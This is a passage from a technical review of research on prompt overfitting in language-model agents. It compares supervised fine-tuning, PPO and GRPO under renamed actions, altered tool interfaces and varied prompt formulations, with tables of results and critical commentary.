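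The model was Llama-3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, Chu and colleagues continued from the same checkpoint with either more fine-tuning or PPO, using equal computation. These are the scores under the unseen rule, in per cent:

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
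| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The V-IRL scores count correct steps, not completed routes. Guessing among four direction words should score higher than the fine-tuned model's 1.3 per cent, so the model probably kept writing compass directions.

PPO's gains in GeneralPoints are small, partly because the new rule also makes the arithmetic harder by using card values above 10, which never appeared in training. Changing only the colour of the cards gives a closer test of prompt overfitting, since the right answer stays the same. Models trained on black suits initially scored 23.6 per cent on red ones. PPO raised this to 41.2 per cent, whereas more supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7 per cent.

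A checking program also comments on each of the PPO agent's attempts, and the agent can then revise its answer. Under the new GeneralPoints rule, PPO gained 5.99 points with ten checks per problem but only 0.48 with one check and the same computation, so most of the gain required revision. Even with one check, PPO did better than fine-tuning, which lost 8.1 points.

PPO failed to correct a model that supervised fine-tuning had already overfitted. After PPO, the model still applied the training rule when the prompt gave a different one. PPO also failed without any prior fine-tuning, because the original model's rambling answers earned no usable reward.

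### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse of the fine-tuned models and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GeneralPoints and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Sokoban data were 3,981 positions on a six-by-six grid with one box, each paired with the right move. The moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but the tests renamed them to numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols such as * and &, leaving the puzzle unchanged. In the GeneralPoints tests, all face cards were worth 5 or 7 instead of 10, which avoided the unfamiliar numbers in Chu and colleagues' test.

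Success under the new instructions usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero. To distinguish a loss of skill from a failure to follow the instructions, Lin and colleagues measured validity, the share of responses that obey the new instructions whether or not they solve the problem. A valid Sokoban move uses one of the new names, and a valid GeneralPoints answer uses the new card values in a legal equation. Validity started high and fell quickly during training.

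Lin and colleagues explain this with the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model learns to use the parts of the prompt that vary between examples, such as the position of the box, and, like policy B in the corridor game, learns to ignore the instructions because they never change.

They tested whether the models were ignoring new instructions by using "fake" environments, in which the prompt gives the new instructions but the scoring follows the old ones. A model should succeed there only if it ignores the prompt's instructions. In fake Sokoban, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 93 per cent and the Llama model 90, close to their ordinary scores of 98 and 92. Llama also scored 68 per cent in fake GeneralPoints, against 71 in the real game. In these cases, the models could still solve the problems but answered according to the old instructions. Qwen, however, scored only 1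 per cent in fake GeneralPoints, so ignoring the new card values can't explain why its success fell from 61 per cent to 24 when the values changed.

If a fixed prompt causes the collapse, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the four move names with random words in every Sokoban training example and defined each word in the prompt. In GeneralPoints, they used several sets of face-card values. They also trained models on both written reasoning and answers, and compared all of these approaches with GRPO on the original prompt. The table gives success rates in per cent. "New" is the average over the three sets of names in Sokoban and over the two card values in GeneralPoints.

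| Task and training | Qwen, original | Qwen, new | Llama, original | Llama, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: SFT, fixed prompt, answers only | 98 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| SFT, fixed prompt, with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 99 | 32 |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| GRPO, fixed prompt | 90 | 67 | 43 | 19 |
| GeneralPoints: SFT, fixed prompt, answers only | 61 | 24 | 71 | 0 |
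| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 78 | 71 | 82 | 68 |
| SFT, fixed prompt, with reasoning | 95 | 90 | 96 | 92 |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 96 | 93 | 97 | 93 |
| GRPO, fixed prompt | 93 | 84 | 92 | 85 |

Varying the move names raised success with new names from 0 to 88 per cent for both models, without reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the fixed prompt caused the collapse in Sokoban.

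Training on answers alone also puts supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the GRPO agents write out their reasoning before they answer. The fairer comparison is between GRPO and fine-tuning with reasoning, both on the fixed prompt. For Qwen, GRPO kept 74 per cent of its original success in Sokoban under new names, while fine-tuning with reasoning kept 58 per cent. In GeneralPoints, GRPO kept 90 per cent and fine-tuning with reasoning kept 95. Llama shows the same pattern. On this evidence, neither method is consistently better at preventing dependence on the prompt. GRPO does not rule it out, since Qwen trained with GRPO still lost 23 points when the moves got new names.

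The comparison has other weaknesses. GRPO started from a model already fine-tuned for ten steps on reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model, which had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Llama trained with GRPO performed poorly even with the original names. In Sokoban, the reward was for matching the expert's next move, which is easier to learn from than a reward given only for finishing the puzzle. Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, which inflates every method's scores, and they did not run GRPO with varied prompts.

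One proposed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it keeps the model closer to its pretrained state. Lin and colleagues tried to give fine-tuning the same property by penalising changes to the weights. For Llama in Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised average success with new names from 0 to 59 per cent but lowered success with the original names from 92 to 77 per cent. They also tried a Kullback–Leibler penalty on the model's outputs, but two rows of those results are identical for Qwen and Llama, which suggests a copying error. Their GRPO runs used no such penalty, so an explicit penalty cannot explain GRPO's results.

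### Longer training and better imitation data

Results for supervised fine-tuning also depend on when training stops. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained several pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, then tested them in other fields. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its instruction-following score was 68.9 per cent, compared with 64.2 before training, and its coding score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1.

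The quality of the data mattered too. Training the same model on lower-quality solutions reduced its instruction-following score to 52.8 per cent and its coding score to 20.4. Weaker models gained little from the long reasoning and tended to copy its length. Even in strong models, the training reduced resistance to harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues tested new subjects, not new wordings of a training prompt, so the recovery they reported doesn't show that longer training removes prompt overfitting. Longer training made the problem worse in Lin and colleagues' answer-only runs and had mixed results in Gu and colleagues' renaming tests.

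### Invalid actions and poor choices

A renamed interface can make an agent fail in two ways. The agent may write an action that the new prompt does not allow, or it may choose badly among the allowed ones. Let $v$ be the probability that its next action is allowed, and $q$ the probability that an allowed action is right. The probability of a right action is then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right}) = vq.$$

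Suppose the prompt renames "up" to "1", and up is the right move. The model gives "up" a probability of 0.90, "1" a probability of 0.08 and the other new names 0.02 between them. It is right 8 per cent of the time if it writes its own answer, but 80 per cent of the time if the program restricts it to the new names.

Aissi and colleagues' agents and GLAM's agent chose from a list of valid actions, so $v$ was always 1, and they did worse under new wording because $q$ fell. Restricting an agent to valid actions is useful, but its performance can still depend on the prompt's wording.

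The fine-tuned Sokoban models in the fake environments had the opposite problem. They usually chose the right move but gave its old name, an error that a translation program could correct. Other cases are harder to classify. With a fixed prompt and written reasoning, Llama solved 43 per cent of the puzzles with numbered moves and 32 per cent in the fake version, compared with 99 per cent with the original names. A game that mixes old and new names fails under both scoring rules, so the remaining quarter may include such games as well as games lost through bad moves.

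The Qwen agent trained with GRPO never succeeded in fake Sokoban, but it still succeeded 69 per cent of the time with numbered moves, down from 90 per cent. The drop may have occurred because the agent occasionally used the old move names or because it chose worse moves under the new ones. A validity score would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues report validity only for supervised training.

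### Tool-calling models before and after reinforcement learning

In the tool-calling experiments of Tajdini and colleagues, GRPO widened the gap between original and altered interfaces for Qwen2.5-3B, from 29.8 to 32.7 points, and narrowed it for Qwen3.5-4B. Splitting the gap by type of alteration shows where it changed:

| Gap to the original interface, in points | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after | Qwen3.5-4B, before | Qwen3.5-4B, after |
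|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and distracting tools | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cheaper or faster tool, user asks for it | 39.5 | 44.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Cheaper or faster tool, no stated preference | 46.0 | 52.4 | 28.9 | 24.6 |

For the smaller model, the gap grew only in tests where the more expensive or slower tool had the familiar name. Training had rewarded calls to familiar names but never the choice of a cheaper or faster tool, so either reliance on names or failure to take cost or speed into account could explain this result. The scoring was also debatable when the user stated no preference, because a more expensive tool with the same description would presumably still have answered the request.

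Replacing every tool name with a neutral label such as "function_01" partly separates these explanations. The smaller model's gap still grew, from 18.3 to 21.2 points, which suggests that familiar names were not the only cause. The larger model's gap also grew, from 8.3 to 11.1 points, although it had shrunk with the original names. With neutral names and no stated preference, GRPO lowered the larger model's accuracy from 58.8 to 52.3 per cent.

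In this last condition, 98.9 per cent of the trained model's errors in the tool name were calls to the costlier or slower equivalent of the right tool, rather than invalid or confused calls. Like the text-game agents, the model made poor choices among allowed actions.

Longer tasks gave a more favourable but less certain result. In simulated customer service, GRPO reduced Qwen3.5-4B's average gap from 4.8 to 2.6 points for an airline and from 6.1 to 2.7 points for a shop. The margins of error on the original airline scores are over ten points, so the airline change could be due to chance.

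### Moving trained agents to new environments

Results from entirely new environments are harder to interpret, because the wording, the available actions, the necessary knowledge and the task all change together. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI and TextCraft, they used SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. The table shows the change in average score, in points:

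| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training in one environment usually improved performance slightly in others, but far less than in the training environment. Task difficulty alone does not explain this gap. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones, which used the same interface, rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard tasks.

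The reverse design keeps the task and changes the interface, as Lin and colleagues did by renaming the moves in Sokoban. They also tested harder puzzles with the original names. Their Qwen agent trained with GRPO solved 67 per cent of the puzzles with new names, but only 34 per cent on a larger grid and 36 per cent with two boxes. Varying the names during fine-tuning solved the renaming problem but did not improve performance on harder puzzles, while training on reasoning helped with two boxes. The two kinds of failure therefore seem to need different remedies. Results from Lv and colleagues are consistent with this, since their GRPO agent coped far better with a new set of tools than with reversed dependencies between tools.

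The worst transfer in Xi and colleagues' study was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. They attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. None of the other four environments provides such a list. But the same agent improved in TextCraft and ALFWorld, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. Reliance on the list may therefore explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Removing the list from BabyAI at test time would test this explanation more directly.

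Xi and colleagues also trained agents in several environments. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. But training in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered an agent's performance in WebShop, where it had not trained, from 38.3 to 23.0.

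Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found more damage. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments, WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or SciWorld (the ScienceWorld of the renaming tests), and tested it in the other three. In one set of runs, the model had already received supervised training on recordings from three of the four environments. In those runs, success was lower after GRPO than before in all twelve combinations of training and test environment, by about four points on average.

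The other set of runs began after a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Further training in ALFWorld then reduced WebShop success from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent, whereas Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had improved in WebShop after ALFWorld training. The two studies used different models, but they also had different starting points. Liu and colleagues' model had only just learned WebShop and could forget it. Earlier supervised training protected this skill in the first set of runs, where success fell only from 38.3 to 30.5 per cent. It didn't protect performance in Sokoban, which wasn't included in the recordings.

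Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training episodes, without changing the task or the reward. For the model with earlier supervised training, the effect was clearest after WebShop training, where the extra text raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent, above the model's starting level of 21.9. After ALFWorld training, success in WebShop stayed at about 30 per cent, well below its starting level. For the other starting model, the extra text helped in WebShop and ALFWorld but slightly reduced success in Sokoban. The reported average gains for that model, 33 to 43 per cent, are also too high, as the published success rates give gains of 20 to 30 per cent.

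## Training on many prompts and interfaces

Liu and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to observations but did not change the prompt template or the action names. A broader remedy is to vary those too, so that no single wording appears in every training episode.

### How multi-prompt training works

At the start of each episode, the trainer picks a formulation from a list and uses it until the episode ends. The game, the goal and the reward stay the same, and the algorithm updates the policy as usual. Aissi and colleagues pick each formulation with equal probability. With $n$ formulations, training then maximises

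$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\theta),$$

so every formulation on the list has its own term in the objective, and a policy that fails under one of them earns less reward.

Varying the interface takes more work. If the prompt renames an action, the program has to translate the new name back, as PIPE does. If the reward compares the agent's tool call with a recorded answer, the trainer has to rename the tool in the answer as well. Under GRPO, all attempts in a group should share one formulation. Otherwise an attempt's advantage would partly reflect how easy its formulation was.

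The earlier example with layout markers shows how variety can help. The log-odds of the right action are the sum of the weight on the content, which all formulations share, and the weight on the current layout's marker. Every update raises the content weight, but with $n$ formulations only one update in $n$ raises a given marker's weight. If all weights start at zero, the log-odds under a layout with a new marker are therefore $n/(n+1)$ of those under the training layouts.

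Suppose training continues until the log-odds of the right action reach 4 under the training layouts, so that the agent picks it 98 per cent of the time. Under a new layout, an agent trained on one formulation is then right 88 per cent of the time, and an agent trained on four is right 96 per cent of the time. But the second agent needs 60 per cent more updates to reach log-odds of 4 in training. The example also assumes that the network strengthens a shared content feature, whereas policy C in the corridor would memorise the list.

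### Four formulations in the text games

Aissi and colleagues trained agents on all four prompt formulations, $P_0$ to $P_3$, for the same number of steps as the agents trained on $P_0$ alone. The table gives the mean success rate over the four formulations. The p-values are from tests of whether the four rates are equal after multi-prompt training.

| Game and model | Trained on $P_0$ | Trained on $P_0$ to $P_3$ | p |
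|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78M | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| TWC-Medium, 780M | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| BabyAI-Text, 78M | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780M | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The mean rose in every case, most for the larger model in BabyAI-Text, where training on $P_0$ alone had transferred poorly. Differences between formulations were also no longer significant. However, the last p-value is hard to reconcile with the published figure of 0.85 ± 0.12. If the ± described the spread across formulations, about 20 test episodes per formulation would be enough to reject equal rates. The ± figures may therefore include differences between training runs, which would also weaken conclusions about the spread after single-prompt training.

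In TWC-Medium, both Flan-T5 models exceeded 90 per cent under $P_0$ when they trained on it alone, but the multi-prompt agents did not match that peak. Aissi and colleagues think that adapting to several formulations is probably harder than adapting to one. The gap may also be due to the equal training time, since each formulation appeared in only about a quarter of the multi-prompt episodes. A longer multi-prompt run would help to distinguish between these explanations.

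The multi-prompt agents had trained on all four formulations, so these averages don't show how the agents handle an unfamiliar prompt. To test this, Aissi and colleagues wrote a held-out formulation, $P_4$, for TWC-Medium. It encloses the whole prompt in curly brackets and opens with a "Context" label, followed by the welcome text of $P_3$. The other labels are new. The goal comes under "What you need to do" and the observation under "What you see", followed by the inventory and the list of actions. $P_4$ therefore mostly recombines things the agents had already seen, including the hint that misplaced objects belong back in their places.

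Agents trained on four formulations succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes under $P_4$ with the 78-million-parameter Flan-T5, 80 per cent with the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 and 66 per cent with GPT-Neo. The Flan-T5 rates were 11 and 7 percentage points below those models' averages on the training formulations, and both differences were only just significant (p = 0.03 and 0.047). GPT-Neo's rate was not significantly different from its training average.

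Aissi and colleagues report no $P_4$ results for agents trained on $P_0$ alone, so their results don't show whether training on four formulations improved performance on a fifth. The nearest comparison is with the $P_0$ agents' performance on the three formulations they had not seen. The earlier calculation gives averages of 73 to 77 per cent for the smaller model and 77 to 81 per cent for the larger one. The multi-prompt agents scored within those ranges on $P_4$, at 77 and 80 per cent. However, $P_4$ could be harder than the other formulations, which would hide a benefit.

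The models also answered questions about household objects in a separate test. Some were multiple-choice, such as which of four items is useful for washing clothes. Others described a series of actions and asked how many objects were in a given place. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 48.7 per cent before training to 49.0 after training on $P_0$ and 50.2 after training on all four formulations. Accuracy on the counting questions rose from 8.8 per cent to 13.4 and 25.3 respectively. The agent never has to count in the game, so the last gain may come from better handling of an unfamiliar question format rather than from more knowledge of the household.

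### ToolRL-DR and altered tool-calling examples

Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, also trained models on altered examples, using a method called ToolRL-DR. It is based on domain randomisation, a technique from robotics in which developers vary the textures, masses and friction in a simulator so that real-world conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot was trained on.

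Zhou and colleagues started from the published ToolRL recipe, which uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 tool-calling examples. The reward gives up to one point for correct formatting and up to three for the right tool and arguments. They kept the code and settings and changed only the examples, using 16 of the benchmark's 22 kinds of change: four to the text, six to the choice of tools and six to the tool metadata. They left out the six kinds of runtime error because a fixed example can't contain a tool's response to the model's own call. Only the changes to the text are close to multi-prompt training, since the others make the task itself harder.

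There are two versions. In ToolRL-DR-Full, every example is altered, and in ToolRL-DR-Mixed about half are. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original items | Reworded or misspelt | Extra tools | Misleading metadata | Runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR-Mixed | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
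| ToolRL-DR-Full | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

ToolRL-DR-Full was as accurate as ToolRL on the original items, to within 6.5 points. It lost about 26 per cent less accuracy to misleading metadata (33.1 points compared with 45.0) and 27 per cent less to runtime errors (23.1 points compared with 31.5), although no training example contained a runtime error.

The method had little effect on tests with rewording and misspelling, because ToolRL lost only two points on them to begin with. It also made no difference when the test added a duplicate or similar tool, even though six of the 16 kinds of change used in training added such tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's size limits how well it can tell such tools apart.

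The agent may have improved on misleading metadata by learning a shortcut. The same rules produced the training and test items, and in two of the six kinds the right tool is always the one with an abbreviated name, so an agent could learn to prefer abbreviations without reading about cost or speed. To partly rule this out, Zhou and colleagues' further experiment compared two models trained on equally large datasets, one with only altered text and extra tools, and the other with all three groups of changes. Accuracy on misleading metadata was 23.0 per cent for the first and 30.3 per cent for the second, compared with 18.8 per cent for ToolRL. The first model could not have learned the abbreviation rule, so its gain of about four points is better evidence of transfer. However, most of the second model's improvement required practice on the same kind of change.

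### Transfer to runtime errors

The 27 per cent reduction for runtime errors is relative to ordinary ToolRL training. The untrained model lost 23.7 points to these errors. Ordinary ToolRL training raised that loss to 31.5, and ToolRL-DR-Full lowered it to 23.1. Training on altered examples therefore avoided the extra loss caused by training on the original ones, but barely improved on the untrained model's loss. After an error, ToolRL-DR-Full was still four points more accurate than the untrained model, about the same as its improvement on the original items.

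Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to greater persistence, meaning that the agent tries again instead of giving up. Their evidence is a count of failure types. Out of 1,194 tests with a runtime error, ToolRL failed 808, and in 380 of these it wrote a message without calling a tool. ToolRL-DR-Full failed 702, about 240 of them without a call. Failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. ToolRL-DR-Full calls tools more often after an error, but the counts don't show why.

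ToolRL-DR may have become more persistent, or it may just be more likely to call a tool in any situation. Requests that no tool can satisfy would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark leaves them out. Repeated errors would test persistence more directly. Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary ToolRL this way, and its accuracy fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent when a timeout could recur up to three times. They report no such result for ToolRL-DR. Some of the measured gain is also of doubtful value, because accuracy rose from 10.6 to 21.6 per cent after authorisation errors, when a retry would normally fail.

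Zhou and colleagues also describe losses shrinking as more training examples are altered. The misleading-metadata results fit this pattern. After runtime errors, though, the Mixed version did as well as the Full version with half as many altered examples. On reworded text, the Mixed version lost more than ToolRL (4.9 points against 2.0), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The gains on metadata and runtime errors are too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test (p < 0.001). But each version comes from a single training run, and the published margins of error don't cover differences between runs. Zhou and colleagues used the public ToolRL model as the baseline without retraining it. They selected their own checkpoints using 79 altered examples, which may have given their models a small advantage on altered tests.

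### Function masking

Function masking replaces a tool's name with a random string so that the name carries no information, whereas rewording the name gives the model a few more names to learn. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used function masking to train small models for phones and other devices. It used supervised fine-tuning on recorded tool calls, but the same change to the data would work in reinforcement learning.

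In each masked example, they replace the names of the functions and their parameters with random strings, and update the recorded answer to match. They also randomise the default values and move them into the parameter descriptions. To answer correctly, the model has to match the request to a description and copy its string. This is like giving the corridor agent two new words in every episode. A policy gains little by memorising declarations, because there are over 200 billion possible eight-letter names. The random move names that prevented the collapse in Sokoban worked in the same way.

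Even familiar names can mislead a model. Lin, Wen and colleagues give the example of a parameter called "timeout", which takes a whole number of seconds in one program and text such as "10s" in another. When they masked the names in a test set, the accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, an existing tool-calling model, dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. Their own model's accuracy dropped much less.

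They also applied their training to DeepSeek-Coder, the model family from which xLAM was trained, using largely the same data as xLAM. At 7 billion parameters, the average score for complete calls over five test sets was 74.9, compared with 67.7 for xLAM. At 1.3 billion, it was 70.9, compared with 66.8. Masking may not account for all of this improvement, because the new training set also included 7,500 examples in which no available function was suitable and the model should call none.

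A smaller experiment varied only the share of masked examples, training Qwen2-1.5B on one dataset and testing it on that dataset and another. Masking a large share of examples slowed learning on the training dataset but improved results on the other. The slower learning resembles the lower peak in the text games, although here results on unfamiliar tools did improve.

*ToolPRM* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. It trains a model to score function calls as another model writes them, and masks the names in part of the training data. The average result on a standard tool-calling benchmark was 85.61 with masking and 84.90 without it. The test measures how well the scores guide another model, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to renamed tools.

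Function masking may have influenced the ToolRL results, because some of ToolRL's training examples come from Hammer. If those examples include masked names, the "ordinary" ToolRL model had been trained to read descriptions before Zhou and colleagues changed anything. That could be one reason why rewording a description reduced its performance so little.

### Varying agent software in developers' reports

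Some developers of coding models now describe similar methods in their technical reports. A coding agent runs inside a harness, the software that writes its prompt, gives it tools, and reads and executes its tool calls. Harnesses differ between products, so a model trained in one may have to work in another.

The KwaiKAT Team describes training across harnesses in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team randomises tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates but keeps the tools' functions the same. It can present the same programming task in many ways because success depends on whether the repository's tests pass. It also exposes the model to missing software packages, temporary command failures and cut-off outputs so that the model learns to continue after a problem. During reinforcement learning, the team uses several kinds of harness to reduce overfitting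 to any one tool protocol, context format or pattern of control.

The model ranked first on one of the team's six benchmarks and second on two others, but the team ran all six in a single harness, Claude Code. The rankings therefore don't measure how well the model performs in other harnesses, or how much the randomisation helped.

In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), increasing the number of tool-call templates in training consistently made the model more robust to changes of format. The templates differ in how they define the tools, how the model has to write a call and how the results are returned. On a test based on five coding environments, the model followed the required format between 83 and 98 per cent of the time, with an average of 92.7 per cent. This rate corresponds to $v$, the probability of an allowed action, and does not show whether the model also chooses better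 actions. The finding concerns varied templates in training generally, so it does not isolate the effect of using them in reinforcement learning.

A developer who knows where an agent will run can also train the model together with the software it will use there. *AgentSpec* (2026) recommends this based on results from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on a simulated delivery job. Training improved the model when it ran alone, but the improvement did not automatically carry over when the developers added separate modules for reasoning or memory. Training with summaries of earlier events in the prompt made the model work better with memory modules. This approach is practical for a company that controls both the model and the software, but a model sold for many coding tools will still run with prompts and interfaces that its developer did not choose.

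## Penalising different behaviour under equivalent prompts

Multi-prompt training scores each prompt formulation separately, without comparing the model's behaviour across them. A consistency penalty increases the training loss when the model treats two presentations of the same situation differently. Aissi and colleagues compare the vectors that the model computes from the two prompts, while Tajdini and colleagues compare the probabilities that it gives to equivalent actions.

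### A penalty on the distance between vectors

In the text games, the penalised agent plays every training episode under $P_0$. The trainer takes states from these episodes and writes each one in all four formulations, $P_0$ to $P_3$. The model computes a vector from each prompt, but it acts and earns reward only under $P_0$.

Aissi and colleagues want two prompts about the same state to have closer vectors than two prompts about different states. Let $z_i^s$ again be the vector for state $s$ in formulation $P_i$, let $s'$ be another state from the same set of episodes, and let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between two vectors. Their description corresponds to a triplet loss, whose standard form is

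$$C^{(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\Big[\max\big(\Delta(z_i^{s}, z_j^{s}) - \Delta(z_i^{s}, z_i^{s'}) + 1,\ 0\big)\Big].$$

The first distance is between two wordings of the same state. The second is between two different states described with the same wording, and it has to exceed the first by a margin of 1.

Suppose the two wordings of one state are 4.0 apart and the two different states are 0.5 apart. The penalty is then 4.0 − 0.5 + 1, or 4.5. Such a model groups prompts by wording, as the untrained models did. If training changes the distances to 0.3 and 2.0, the sum is −0.7, so the penalty is 0 and this triplet no longer affects the update.

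The second distance stops the model from minimising the loss by giving every prompt the same vector, which would erase the information about the state. That solution would work if the loss only pulled matching vectors together, but with the second distance included, identical vectors give a loss of 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

Making all the vectors longer can also lower the penalty. If the squared distances are 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.8. Doubling the length of every vector raises the squared distances to 1.2 and 2.0, and the penalty falls to 0.2 although no vector has changed direction. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) uses a triplet loss to learn how actions change an observation. It rules out this problem by fixing the length of the vectors, and it uses a margin of 0.2. Aissi and colleagues mention no such constraint. But training with their penalty also changed the cosine similarities,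 which don't depend on length, so the training cannot only have lengthened the vectors.

The complete loss adds the average penalty over all pairs of formulations to the PPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}}(P_0) + \frac{\alpha}{16}\sum_{i=0}^{3}\sum_{j=0}^{3} C^{(i,j)}.$$

Aissi and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5, which they found balanced the two parts better. In four of the 16 pairs, $i$ and $j$ are the same formulation, so the first distance is zero and the penalty only pushes different states apart until the distance between them is at least 1.

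The agent never plays under $P_1$, $P_2$ or $P_3$ in training, but they are not held out, because this loss uses them. Only $P_4$, which has curly brackets and new labels, tests the penalised agent on an unfamiliar prompt.

### The choice of token and layer

The penalty applies to one vector per prompt, which for Flan-T5 is the encoder's output for the first token. Aissi and colleagues also tried the average over all tokens, which performed much worse. Success rates under $P_0$ to $P_3$ were 97, 91, 95 and 93 per cent with the first token, and 85, 71, 82 and 66 per cent with the average.

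Aissi and colleagues don't name the model in this comparison, but the first-token results average 94 per cent, which is also the mean for the smallest Flan-T5 in the household game. If they used that model, the averaged version (76 per cent) did no better than training on $P_0$ without any penalty (80 per cent). They think a penalty on the first token affects the other tokens through attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. The averages for reordered prompts are also probably similar to begin with, which may leave the penalty less to correct.

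GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so the first token's vector is the same for every state, and a penalty on that vector could not separate states. Aissi and colleagues therefore add an extra token at the start of the prompt and let only this token attend to everything after it. The later tokens can also attend to it, so its vector can influence the choice of action.

The extra token also changes the network by giving GPT-Neo a summary of the whole prompt, which an ordinary left-to-right model lacks. This could help the agent even without a penalty. Unless the comparison agents had the same token, the GPT-Neo results combine the effects of the token and the penalty.

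Aissi and colleagues tested the penalty on the first five layers of GPT-Neo and found that it worked better in the earlier ones. They suggest that this leaves the later layers free to learn the task.

### Results in the text games

The agents in all three training schemes below trained for the same number of steps. The table gives mean success over $P_0$ to $P_3$, and the p-value is from a test of whether the penalised agent's four success rates are equal.

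| Game and model | $P_0$ only | $P_0$ to $P_3$ | $P_0$ with penalty | p, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78M | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| TWC-Medium, 780M | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| BabyAI-Text, 78M | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780M | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The penalty raised the mean by 6 to 19 points over training on $P_0$ alone. Compared with multi-prompt training, the mean was 2 to 6 points higher in three cases and 3 points lower in the fourth. In BabyAI-Text, the smallest model's success rate still varied across the four formulations. GPT-Neo did about equally well there under $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ but worse under the prose of $P_3$, which suggests that the penalty had not removed its dependence on layout.

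The difference was larger on the held-out formulation, $P_4$. Under $P_4$, the penalised agents succeeded in 92 per cent of household games with the 78-million-parameter model, 86 per cent with the 780-million-parameter model and 76 per cent with GPT-Neo, which is 15, 6 and 10 points higher than the multi-prompt agents. None of these rates differed significantly from the same agent's average on the four formulations used in the loss.

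This is the best evidence that the penalty reduces prompt overfitting, but it comes from one game and one template, which is partly recombined from the others. A stronger test would leave out one of the original formulations altogether, for example by applying the penalty to $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ and testing on $P_3$.

### What happened to the vectors

The penalty changed the vectors as intended. In the 780-million-parameter model, the average similarity between two wordings of one state (Inter) was 0.812, compared with 0.458 after training on $P_0$ alone. The similarity between different states in one wording (Intra) fell from 0.997 to 0.939. In a two-dimensional map of GPT-Neo's vectors, the clusters for the four formulations overlapped. The saliency scores for parts of the prompt became more even across formulations.

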